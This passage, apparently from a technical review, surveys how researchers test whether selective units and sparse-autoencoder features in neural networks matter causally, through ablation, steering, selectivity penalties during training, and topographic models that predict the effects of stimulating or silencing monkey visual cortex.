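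To see how this works, suppose the stream carries a running total of evidence that a verb should be plural. Neuron P adds 4 and other early neurons add 2, for a total of 6. A later neuron, Q, reads this total and makes up any shortfall below 5:

$$Q = \max(0,\; 5 - \text{total})$$

Q is normally inactive. If an experimenter removes P, the total evidence falls from 6 to 2, but Q then adds 3, which brings it to 5. Removing P therefore lowers the total by only 1 unit, although P normally supplies 4.

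The gradient method would wrongly predict a loss of 4. With the total at 6, a small change in P does not activate Q, so the final evidence changes by exactly as much as P does. The method multiplies this rate of 1 by P's activity, which is 4. The gradient accounts for later neurons that respond to small changes, but not for those that respond only to large ones.

Compensation can occur without a neuron like Q because, in most transformers, each head and block rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Suppose the stream has two components, 3 from the removed neuron and 4 from others. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8. Without the first component, the length is 4, and the second becomes 4/4 = 1. This increase of a quarter makes up for part of the loss if both components favour the same answer.

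An experimenter can measure the compensation by removing P twice, once as usual and once with all later neurons held at their normal activity. The final evidence falls by 1 in the first case and by 4 in the second, so later layers compensate for the difference of 3. In a real model, holding the rescaling factors fixed as well would show how much of the compensation comes from rescaling.

Neurons like Q are easy to overlook. Q is inactive on ordinary sentences, so it has no measurable preference and its gradient-times-activation score is zero. Removing Q alone changes nothing. But removing only P lowers the final evidence from 6 to 5, while removing both P and Q lowers it to 2.

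## Activating selective units and features in artificial networks

When backup units hide the effect of removing a unit, experimenters can instead raise the unit's activity and see whether the output shifts towards what the unit responds to most strongly. This is like microstimulation in cortex, except that experimenters know exactly which units they changed and by how much.

### Trees and doors in generated images

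Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, tried this on generators, networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture through a series of convolutional layers. Their generators made pictures of churches, bedrooms and other scenes. They matched units to objects by overlap, much as in the ski-resort experiment. One unit, for example, was active wherever a dining table appeared. But a generator's units are active before the picture exists, so this match is a correlation with the output, more like choice probability than tuning.

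To test whether units cause an object, Bau and colleagues switched them off by setting them to zero, and on by setting them to their average activity in places where the object appears. They defined the causal effect as

$$\text{effect} = (\text{amount of the object with units on}) - (\text{amount with units off})$$

and searched for the 20 units, out of 512 in a layer, with the largest effect on each object. Switching off the relevant 20 removed most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, perhaps because the network had learned that bedrooms always have them.

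The researchers then switched on 20 door units at single positions in pictures of churches. When the position was on a building, a door appeared whose size, orientation and style suited the wall. Existing doors grew larger. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The change spread through the later layers in all these cases, but it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Activating the door units is therefore sufficient to produce a door only against a suitable background. The researchers could not explain how later layers suppress the signal elsewhere.

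The researchers chose these units by their effects, so the experiment does not show how well a unit's preference predicts its effect. Another of their tests comes closer, because it chose units by what accompanied their activity. They looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit and flagged 20 units whose pictures had obvious flaws. Switching these off reduced a standard measure of the distance from real photographs from 43.2 to 27.1, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.2. However, the test pictures strongly activated the flagged units, which made a large effect more likely.

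### Shifting neurons in language models

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) asked whether the neurons that encode a grammatical property are the ones a model uses. They studied a multilingual model that represents each word with 768 neurons per layer. Two of their methods ranked neurons by how much they helped a classifier identify a property such as tense or gender. A third ranked them by the difference in average activity between groups such as masculine and feminine words.

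They then shifted the top neurons from their average for one gender towards their average for the other. For Spanish, shifting 50 neurons in an early layer led to errors in 49% of predictions. In 37% of predictions, the model made the intended error, giving the same word with the other gender. Setting the same neurons to zero led to errors in only 1%, so removing them would not have been enough to show their effect on gender.

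The ranking whose top few neurons gave classifiers the most information was usually worse for choosing neurons to change the output than a simple ranking by difference in averages. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. However, they shifted each neuron in proportion to its difference in averages, so the simple ranking favoured the neurons that would move furthest. They moved the top neuron by eight times that difference, which probably took it well outside its normal range.

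Activating single neurons is a poor way to steer a model, even when the neurons are very selective. In the 17-model study of language neurons described earlier, Wu and colleagues also held the neurons most selective for a concept at a chosen level of activity. This degraded the text without introducing the concept. They had more success adding a direction across the whole residual stream. They computed the direction for Paris by subtracting the average activity for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about Paris, and adding it made a neutral story turn towards the Eiffel Tower. As they added the direction more strongly, its effect on the model's word probabilities rose and then fell, so failing to steer at one strength is weak evidence that a direction has no effect.

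### Sparse autoencoder features

Because most neurons respond to a mixture of things, researchers often look for directions in activity that each correspond to one concept. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that learns thousands of such directions, called features. It has to reconstruct the model's activity $x$ while keeping only a few features active at a time:

$$a_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i a_i d_i + b$$

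Here $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero, and $b_i$ and $b$ are constants. The direction $e_i$ determines when the feature is active, and $d_i$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. To steer the model, an experimenter adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the residual stream while the model generates text.

Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it most. Training makes the features good at reconstructing activity, but does not require that adding $d_i$ make the model write about whatever activates the feature.

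### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. They first compared $d_i$ with the model's output vocabulary to list the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, they boosted the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list:

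$$\text{output score} = P_{\text{boosted}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ is its probability. If boosting moves a very unlikely token to the top with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than produce "primary" itself. A feature in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and a moderate boost made the model write a sentence about a girl's messy hair.

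Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 features in two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features scored highly on both. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing $e_i$ with the model's input vocabulary and $d_i$ with its output vocabulary. In Llama and Gemma, they also compared removing a feature that their method linked to particular output words with removing an equally strong feature that had no such link. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the linked feature changed the score of its top word more.

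A feature can be highly selective and still have a low input score. For example, if a feature responds only to text in which "hair" is likely to come next, its most activating tokens would be other words. So the two scores show that the words that activate a feature often differ from those it promotes, but they don't show whether more selective features have larger effects.

Choosing features by output score improved steering. Steered texts contained 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 when the researchers kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Some of this gain comes from using the same token lists to choose the features and to judge the texts.

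### Do good detectors steer well?

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering separately for sets of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a response that just repeats a concept word such as "hair" scores close to zero.

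| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in average activity | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear classifier detected concepts as well as the difference in averages did, but steered the model less than half as well. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Across the nine methods with both scores, the rank correlation between detection and steering is 0.33.

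Unit U in the toy system suggests one reason why a classifier can detect faces well but work badly for steering. The best face detector subtracts part of U's activity from C's to cancel their shared noise, so steering along its weights would raise C and lower U. A real face raises C but leaves U unchanged, so the difference between the average activity for faces and for objects correctly points along C alone.

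Arad and colleagues tested their selection method on the same benchmark and reported a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's original scores for autoencoder features, which were 0.191 and 0.140 in the two layers they used. When they repeated the test without selection, the scores were already 0.293 and 0.387. Selection raised them to 0.546 and 0.470, which is 1.9 and 1.2 times as high.

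Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found stronger evidence that what a feature responds to predicts what it produces. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They kept the 50 features whose activity best matched a tag and chose a separate steering strength for each. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a retraining method that takes little compute, though prompting worked better overall. The selection also used the output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Even with their old labels, the selected features steered better than random ones.

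Jørgensen and Hansen's results may differ from AxBench's partly because their features had better labels, and a mislabeled feature cannot produce the concept it is named for. They also kept only the clearest matches, while AxBench needed a feature for every concept on its list. A close match between a feature and a topic may therefore be a better predictor of how well the feature steers than a high detection score on a small set of texts.

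*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the closeness of a feature's direction $d_i$ to other features' directions partly predicts how strongly an experimenter must steer the feature to get a fixed effect. The rank correlation reached an absolute value of 0.55 in Gemma models and 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. These distances are computed from the autoencoder's weights, without data on what activates the feature.

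### Does the model use what steers it?

A feature that can steer a model might play no part in the model's ordinary processing. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a published feature in Gemma 2 that is more active for films, songs and other entities that the model has no information about. With strong steering on this feature, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about such entities, up from 33%.

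That steering pushed the feature far beyond its normal range at many tokens. Che and Li next changed the feature only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant. Setting it to the extreme value used in the published steering raised the share by 12 points. Like the oversized boost to B1 under reader 2, a very large push may activate later computations that the feature never normally triggers.

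They then paired questions about known and unknown entities and exchanged the feature's natural values between them. *Installation* gives a known-entity question the value from an unknown-entity question:

$$\text{installation} = \frac{\text{declined after installing the value} - \text{declined normally}}{\text{natural difference between the two kinds of question}}$$

A result of 1 means that the feature's natural value alone reproduces the whole difference. *Removal* makes the opposite exchange and measures how much of the difference disappears. The researchers also tested directions computed from the difference in average activity between known and unknown entities. In addition, they tested 147 features that help a small model, Pythia-70M, match verbs to singular or plural subjects.

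| What they exchanged | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 singular–plural features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Adding the Llama direction at this token is nearly enough to produce the behavior, but removing it changes almost nothing, as with B1 under reader 1. The Gemma direction is closer to B1 under reader 2, where removal has a larger effect than addition. Both directions distinguish the same two kinds of entity, so this difference can't be inferred from their selectivity. Removal may also understate their importance, because the researchers changed only one token and later layers could compensate. In a separate test, removing a refusal direction at one token lowered refusals by 5 or 6 percentage points,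 while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

Che and Li conclude that steering shows only that a feature can control the output. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind chatbot personas, defends steering as a way to discover what a feature does. Removing one of several redundant features may have little effect, but steering with it can still show what it does. The paper acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal activity.

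Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found both of these problems. Suppressing any one of three features left unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three together reduced the output to placeholder text. When they steered with features named after text in which an AI describes its own limitations, one model switched to a contemplative voice and another to a collective "we". The names described when the features were active, but not everything the features could cause.

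Redundancy could also explain part of the weak installation result in Gemma. If eight features contributed equally to declining a question, installing the natural value of one would reproduce about an eighth of the difference, close to the observed 0.12. A strong push on that feature could match the combined effect of all eight. Installing the natural values of the whole group, as Che and Li did with the singular–plural features, would test this. In Gemma, even the direction of the average difference across the whole residual stream reached only 0.27, so the rest of the signal may lie at other tokens or in a form that one direction cannot capture.

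## Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos stress that experiments on a trained network cannot show whether it had to develop selective units. In the toy system, reader 2 needs B1, but reader 3 does just as well with only C, which is much less selective. If training could have produced reader 3 instead, the task does not require units like B1. To find out, an experimenter has to train new networks while encouraging or discouraging selectivity, then compare their performance.

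### Adding selectivity to the loss

*Selectivity considered harmful* adds the selectivity index to the loss that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{u,l}$$

Here $SI_{u,l}$ is the index of unit $u$ in layer $l$, $U_l$ is the number of units in that layer, and $L$ is the number of layers. Averaging within each layer first stops the later layers, which have more units, from dominating the average. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α at −1, lowering the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the total loss as long as cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13. The output layer is exempt because its units have to be selective for classes.

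Leavitt and Morcos trained an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and a 20-layer and a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies with different random starting weights.

| Network | Average selectivity without a penalty | Average selectivity with a penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
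| 18 layers, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | Not significant |
| 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| 16 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| 16 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

All three networks could therefore lose most of their class selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Only the 18-layer network became more accurate, improving from 51.6% to 53.6%, and it did best with a moderate penalty on selectivity. Once its average selectivity fell below about 0.10, it became less accurate than an unpenalized network.

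Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward tested lowered accuracy in all three networks, and at α = 5 the 18-layer network's accuracy was only about 25%. The reward also left some units in the 20-layer network permanently inactive, but these do not fully explain the loss, because accuracy still collapsed when the researchers switched to a type of unit that cannot get stuck at zero. The units also did not become selective simply by staying inactive for almost every image. At α = 0.7, accuracy in the 20-layer network had already fallen by 5 points, although most of its units still responded to more than 80% of images.

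Part of the harm may come from rewarding selectivity in every layer. The early layers of an 18-layer network of this type have only 64 channels. If each channel responded to only one class, these layers could carry no information about most of the 200 classes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell immediately when the researchers rewarded selectivity only in the last three layers.

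### Did selectivity move to combinations of units?

A network could satisfy the penalty and keep its selectivity by spreading it over several units. Suppose one unit's response is 6 to faces and 4 to objects, and another's is 4 to faces and 6 to objects. Each has a selectivity index of 0.2. But three times the first minus twice the second gives 10 for faces and 0 for objects, an index of 1.0. The next layer can compute this weighted sum as easily as it can use a single face unit.

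Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty had only remixed the units. One test compared networks using a similarity measure that ignores any reversible linear remixing of units. If the penalty had only remixed them, a penalized and an unpenalized network should have been about as similar as two penalized networks with different starting weights. The penalized and unpenalized networks were less similar than that at every penalty strength except the weakest one in the 18-layer network.

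The other was to search each layer for the rotation of its activity that gave the highest average selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units. But the maximum barely changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks had kept class-selective combinations there. This is unsurprising, because the output layer has to separate the classes with weighted sums. The experiment therefore shows that a network can do without selective units in those layers, but not without selectivity altogether.

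Experiments that penalized selectivity in only some layers also suggest that it matters more near the output. Penalizing it in the first three layers improved the 18-layer network and hardly affected the 20-layer one. Penalizing it in the last three layers improved the 18-layer network by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak, while the 20-layer network got worse.

### Selective units in the first epochs

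Ranadive and colleagues, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, examined why networks develop class selectivity if they can do without most of it. They followed 50-layer networks through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first epoch. It then fell in the early and middle layers over the next three to five epochs and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

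The researchers also removed units at different stages of training, either at random or starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more harm in the first epochs than later on, while the harm from random removal stayed roughly constant. The change was clear in two of these three groups of layers and weaker in the third. Even in the first epochs, though, random removal did more damage. In the last group of layers, removing selective units was more harmful than random removal throughout training.

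To test whether the early rise in selectivity helps the network learn, Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty (α = −20) to the early and middle layers at different times:

| Timing of the penalty | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, never lifted | Clearly lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From the start, lifted after four epochs | Recovers by epoch 20 |
| Starting at any epoch from 1 to 5, never lifted | Close to an unpenalized network |

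So the network hardly needs class selectivity in these layers after the first epoch. The second row shows that networks that missed the early rise in selectivity caught up once the penalty ended, so Ranadive and colleagues' conclusion that this rise is critical to successful training is too strong. These networks may have gone through a selective phase later, in which case a network might need such a phase at some point, but not necessarily in the first epoch.

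Some of the damage from a strong penalty may come from disrupting early learning rather than from the lack of selective units. At α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.35 in the penalized layers adds 7 to the loss, about the same as the cross-entropy of a network that guesses among 1,000 classes (6.9). An untrained network could reduce this penalty by making its units respond alike to every image, which would destroy other useful information too. Doing this would increase the classification loss more in a network that has already learned something. A penalty of α = −1 from the start made little difference, and rewarding selectivity in the first epochs was also harmful. Strong penalties and strong rewards both made the network predict a few classes too often at first. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property would help to separate the two explanations.

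It is also unclear why selectivity rises so early. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represented images in similar ways during the first epochs, as they would if the network were still nearly linear. They suggest that early layers then learn crude class detectors, whose signals later layers can use directly through connections that skip the layers in between.

### Other properties that change with selectivity

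The penalty changes other properties of a network along with its selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested penalized networks on images with blur, noise and other common kinds of damage. Reducing selectivity raised the 18-layer network's average accuracy on these images from 13.5% to 17%, but it also made the networks easier to fool with *adversarial* changes, small alterations calculated to cause a wrong answer. In the early layers, activity varied along more independent directions, and individual units became more consistently sensitive to changes in the image.

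Training for robustness also changes selectivity. Training on artificially altered images, which makes networks more robust to ordinary image damage, lowered selectivity, while training against adversarial changes raised it. A gain or loss of accuracy under the penalty could therefore come from any of these linked properties. The 2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet shows that a less selective network can be more accurate, but not that selective units were reducing the original network's accuracy.

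The penalty also applies only to class selectivity. Since an edge detector can have almost no class selectivity, a network with very low average class selectivity could still have many units that respond selectively to particular edges, textures or parts of objects. Leavitt and Morcos confirmed their effect with a second measure, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one class, but it also measures class selectivity. Their results provide little evidence about units like the snow and tree detectors in the scene network.

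Another kind of penalty can change the causal effects of units while barely changing their average selectivity. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) placed the units of an image-recognizing transformer on a grid and penalized differences between the weights of neighbours. They then took the 16 units that were most active for a class, copied their activity from an image of that class into the network's processing of a different image, and measured how much the output changed. Copying these units had 1.68 times the effect of copying 16 random units without the penalty, and 2.79 times the effect with a strong penalty. Average selectivity was nearly the same in both cases (0.234 and 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. This is only modest evidence that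 the same selectivity can go with different causal importance, because an average over all units could hide a change in the few that were tested.

### Necessary for one network or for the task

The claim that selective units are necessary can mean either that a particular trained network fails without them or that no network of that kind can learn the task without them. Neither implies the other. One trained network may depend heavily on selective units even though another learns the task without them. Every network that learns the task might also need selective units at some stage of training but not use them afterward.

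Small networks can solve the same task with more or less selective neurons, depending on where training starts. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied when networks develop *monosemantic* neurons, which each respond to a single feature of the input. Starting the neurons with a negative bias, which made them harder to activate, led training to highly monosemantic solutions with slightly better performance.

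It is even possible to change the selectivity of units without changing what a network computes. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, take a unit that responds to, say, dogs, violins and oceans, and work out which earlier units drive each response. They then divide its incoming weights among three new subunits, so that

$$w = w^{(1)} + w^{(2)} + w^{(3)}$$

and the subunits' activities always add up to the input of the original unit. The new network gives exactly the same outputs, but an experimenter can now remove the response to violins and leave most of the response to dogs. The result of an ablation thus depends partly on how the network divides a calculation among its units. This method needs extra units and a step that adds them together again, so it does not show that a network of fixed size could be equally selective.

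The benefit of selectivity can also depend on what each unit can compute. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), penalizing the total size of the input weights led units to specialize in narrow bands of sound frequency. Simple units benefited from such selective inputs, but units with more internal memory could largely compensate for lacking them.

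### Tests in language models

Some researchers have tried to improve language models by suppressing monosemantic neurons. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposed this after observing that such neurons seem to become rarer as models grow. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, applied the idea while training Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by how far its activity strayed from its average, relative to its usual variation:

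$$\text{score} = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's current activity, $\bar{z}$ its average and $S^2$ its variance. In two middle layers, they penalized the 2% of neurons with the highest scores.

Averaged over three multiple-choice tests, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the size of the model and whether the prompt included worked examples. This is weak evidence that selective neurons are harmful. On one of the tests, which has four options per question, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. In the 410-million-parameter model without worked examples, switching off neurons at random during training (*dropout*) produced the same average gain as the penalty. The models received only a tenth of their normal training. The penalty also discourages any unusually strong activity, whatever the neuron responds to, so it is a less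 direct test of selectivity than the one in image networks.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) argues instead for encouraging monosemanticity. It reports that monosemanticity correlates with greater capacity within a model, and it increases monosemanticity by penalizing features that vary together. A survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), calls the question unsettled.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons selective for the agent in a sentence, the person or thing that performs the action. The experimenters set these neurons' weights to zero in trained models, then trained the models further on a task about who did what. The two smaller models scored 2.9% and 1.9% lower than they did with the neurons intact, but the two larger ones scored 1.9% and 14.4% higher. The paper suggests that the larger models had developed redundant or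 interfering signals. The further training could also have let other neurons take over. Attributing the gains to selectivity would require showing that removing the same number of random neurons helps less.

The timing of selectivity also seems to differ between language models and image networks. *TopK Language Models* (2025) found that neurons became more specialized during training, with no sign of an early peak. One neuron at first responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later did so in almost all of them. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found that neurons selective for concepts were concentrated in the first layer early in training, probably because the model relied on the words themselves. By step 100,000, these neurons were distributed very differently across layers. Both findings are observational. Penalizing selectivity at different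 stages of training, as Ranadive and colleagues did, would test whether language models also depend on selective neurons mainly at the start.

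## Network models that predict the effects of stimulating or silencing cortex

Researchers can't look up the readout weights in a monkey's brain, but they can build a network whose units respond somewhat like neurons in IT and intervene on the network instead. They silence or activate the units that correspond to a piece of cortex, calculate how the network's choices change, and compare the result with a monkey's choices after an injection silences that cortex or a current stimulates it.

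### Giving units a location

An ordinary image-recognition network cannot predict the effects of stimulating or silencing cortex, because its units have no position in any tissue. Muscimol silences neurons within a millimetre or two of the needle, but nothing in the network determines which units that would include. Each value in a feature map has a position in the picture, but the order of the maps is arbitrary. Shuffling the maps and rearranging the next layer's weights to match would leave the outputs unchanged.

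A *topographic network* gives each unit a fixed place on a two-dimensional sheet, and training makes neighbouring units respond similarly. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, built one from an 18-layer convolutional network. In the layer they compared with the human counterpart of IT, 25,088 units lie on a sheet of 49 square centimetres, which gives about five units per square millimetre. An injection 3 millimetres across would cover about 36 units, whereas in real cortex it would cover roughly 750,000 neurons.

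Training minimizes a task loss plus a spatial loss for each layer $k$:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \alpha\,SL_k, \qquad SL_k = 1 - \text{Corr}(r, D), \qquad D_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_{ij} + 1}$$

For each pair of nearby units $i$ and $j$, $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between their responses to a batch of images, and $d_{ij}$ is their distance on the sheet. $\text{Corr}(r, D)$ is the correlation across pairs between $r$ and the inverse distance $D$. The task was contrastive learning without labels, and α was 0.25.

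Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line at 0, 1 and 4 millimetres. The inverse distances, calculated as 1/(1 + distance), are 0.5 for units 1 and 2, 0.25 for units 2 and 3, and 0.2 for units 1 and 3. If the response correlations for these pairs are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, they increase linearly with inverse distance, and the spatial loss is 0. If the positions of units 2 and 3 were swapped, units 1 and 2, which have the most similar responses, would be 4 millimetres apart, and the loss would be 1.74.

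Units don't move during the main training, so the network can lower the spatial loss only by changing what they respond to. This is difficult in a convolutional network, because units in different places share the same filter, and changing one changes the others. Margalit and colleagues therefore arranged the units before the main training. They trained an ordinary network and placed units that responded to the same part of the picture close together. They then tried five million swaps between random pairs of neighbours, undoing any that increased the spatial loss. Finally, they froze the positions, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network again with both losses.

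The loss has no term for faces, but units that respond to faces are active for the same images, so their responses correlate, and the spatial loss is lower when they are neighbours. Lee, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic deep artificial neural networks reproduce the hallmarks of the primate inferior*, used an earlier version of this training, which they justified as a way to keep the wiring between neurons short. The training produced clusters of face units that quantitatively matched the face patches in IT, unless the training images were highly unnatural. In the 2024 networks, category clusters did not form without the spatial loss, and the maps deteriorated when its weight was very high.

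The spatial loss slightly reduces accuracy. With an added linear readout, the topographic networks classified 43.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 48.5% for networks trained on the task alone. Their maps also differ from those in human brains. The category patches are similar in number and size, but the networks have a large place-selective patch with face patches on either side, an arrangement that human cortex lacks. If a simulated injection spilled over the edge of a face patch, it might therefore affect the wrong category.

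### Turning an injection or a current into numbers

In an early simulation, Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo (2018), in *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex*, set patches of neighbouring units to zero. They varied the patch size and tested many random locations in ten topographic networks, examining how large the losses were and how unevenly they fell across object-recognition tasks. The topographic networks matched the monkeys only slightly better than networks with units in random positions.

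Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT*, used *perturbation modules* instead of simply setting units' activity to zero. A module converts the details of an intervention, such as the amount of muscimol, into a change in activity at each distance from the needle, fibre or electrode. The muscimol and light modules suppress activity, and the microstimulation module adds it. Schrimpf and colleagues based the modules on measurements of neural activity and did not fit them to behaviour.

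Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, give the formula for microstimulation:

$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f,\; r_{\max}) \cdot e^{-d/\lambda(I)}$$

Here $\Delta r(d)$ is the added firing at distance $d$ from the electrode, $r_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline of 30 spikes per second, $f$ is the number of pulses per second, and γ is the number of spikes that each pulse adds. The limit $r_{\max}$ of 200 spikes per second prevents unrealistic activity. The space constant λ sets how quickly the effect fades with distance and grows with the current $I$. In this formula, a stronger current spreads the effect further but does not increase its peak. This is a simplification, since Histed and colleagues found that a stronger current mainly recruited more cells within roughly the same volume.

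At 300 pulses per second, the peak reaches its limit if each pulse adds at least 0.57 spikes. The added activity then falls off as follows, where the last column assumes that units are spread evenly over a flat sheet:

| Distance from electrode | Decay factor | Added spikes per second | Share of all added activity within this distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | – |
| One space constant | 0.37 | 74 | 26% |
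| Two space constants | 0.14 | 27 | 59% |
| Three space constants | 0.05 | 10 | 80% |

Units one space constant from the tip get only about a third of the peak added activity, but many more units lie further out than near the tip, so nearly three-quarters of the added activity is beyond this distance. The preferences of the surrounding tissue should therefore matter a great deal, as Afraz, Kiani and Esteky found when they stimulated face-selective sites with and without face-selective neighbours.

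### Predicting experiments that were already published

Schrimpf and colleagues tested their topographic model on five results from four studies of IT in monkeys. Two results showed how muscimol and light affected judging whether a face was male or female. The other three showed how muscimol affected recognizing objects, and how current affected telling faces from other objects and telling whether two faces were identical. The model reproduced the main qualitative finding in all five, at least for pictures on the side opposite the intervention. A model with its IT units in random positions reproduced only one.

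The random layout fails because it mixes preferences together. No site is more face-selective than another, so the model cannot reproduce differences between face sites and other sites.

The model matched all five results, but four concern faces, and someone with only a map of face selectivity could have guessed most of them. From the map, they would expect silencing a face cluster to impair judgements of faces and stimulating one to favour the answer "face". The experiments were also public before the test, and the match was only qualitative, so the model did not have to get the size of any effect right. The body patch that Kumar and colleagues stimulated would be a harder test, because the effect of stimulating it depended on which answers were available and where their targets were.

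### Choosing electrodes and images with a model

Mehrer and colleagues used a topographic model to plan new experiments on two macaques with grids of electrodes in IT. The locations of a trained network's patches depend on its random starting weights, so the researchers first had to match the model's sheet to each monkey's cortex.

They recorded the monkey's responses to 4,000 computer-generated images a few days before the stimulation. For each of 43 candidate networks, trained on different collections of photographs, they measured how well a weighted sum of the network's units predicted the responses at each grid. The best network explained 27% of the variance for a grid in one monkey and 19% in the other. They then moved a simulated 64-electrode grid across the network's sheet in different orientations. At each position, they correlated the responses of every simulated electrode with those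 of its real counterpart. They kept the position with the highest average correlation, which gave each real electrode a matching site in the model.

The spatial loss did not improve predictions of the recordings. An otherwise identical network trained without it explained up to 27% of the variance in the first monkey, the same as the best topographic network. The layout was useful only for working out which model units a current would affect.

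The researchers next used the method of Papale, De Luca and Roelfsema to make sequences of seven pictures for each electrode. Each sequence was meant to gradually raise the response at that electrode, from five standard deviations below its average to five above, without changing the responses at the other electrodes. They preferred sequences with a steady change and little noise.

On each trial, the monkey saw one picture from the sequence for 200 milliseconds and then chose which of the two end pictures looked more like it. On a random half of trials, a 50-microampere current pulsed 300 times per second from 75 to 275 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The monkey earned juice for correct answers, except that rewards were random for the middle picture, which had no correct answer.

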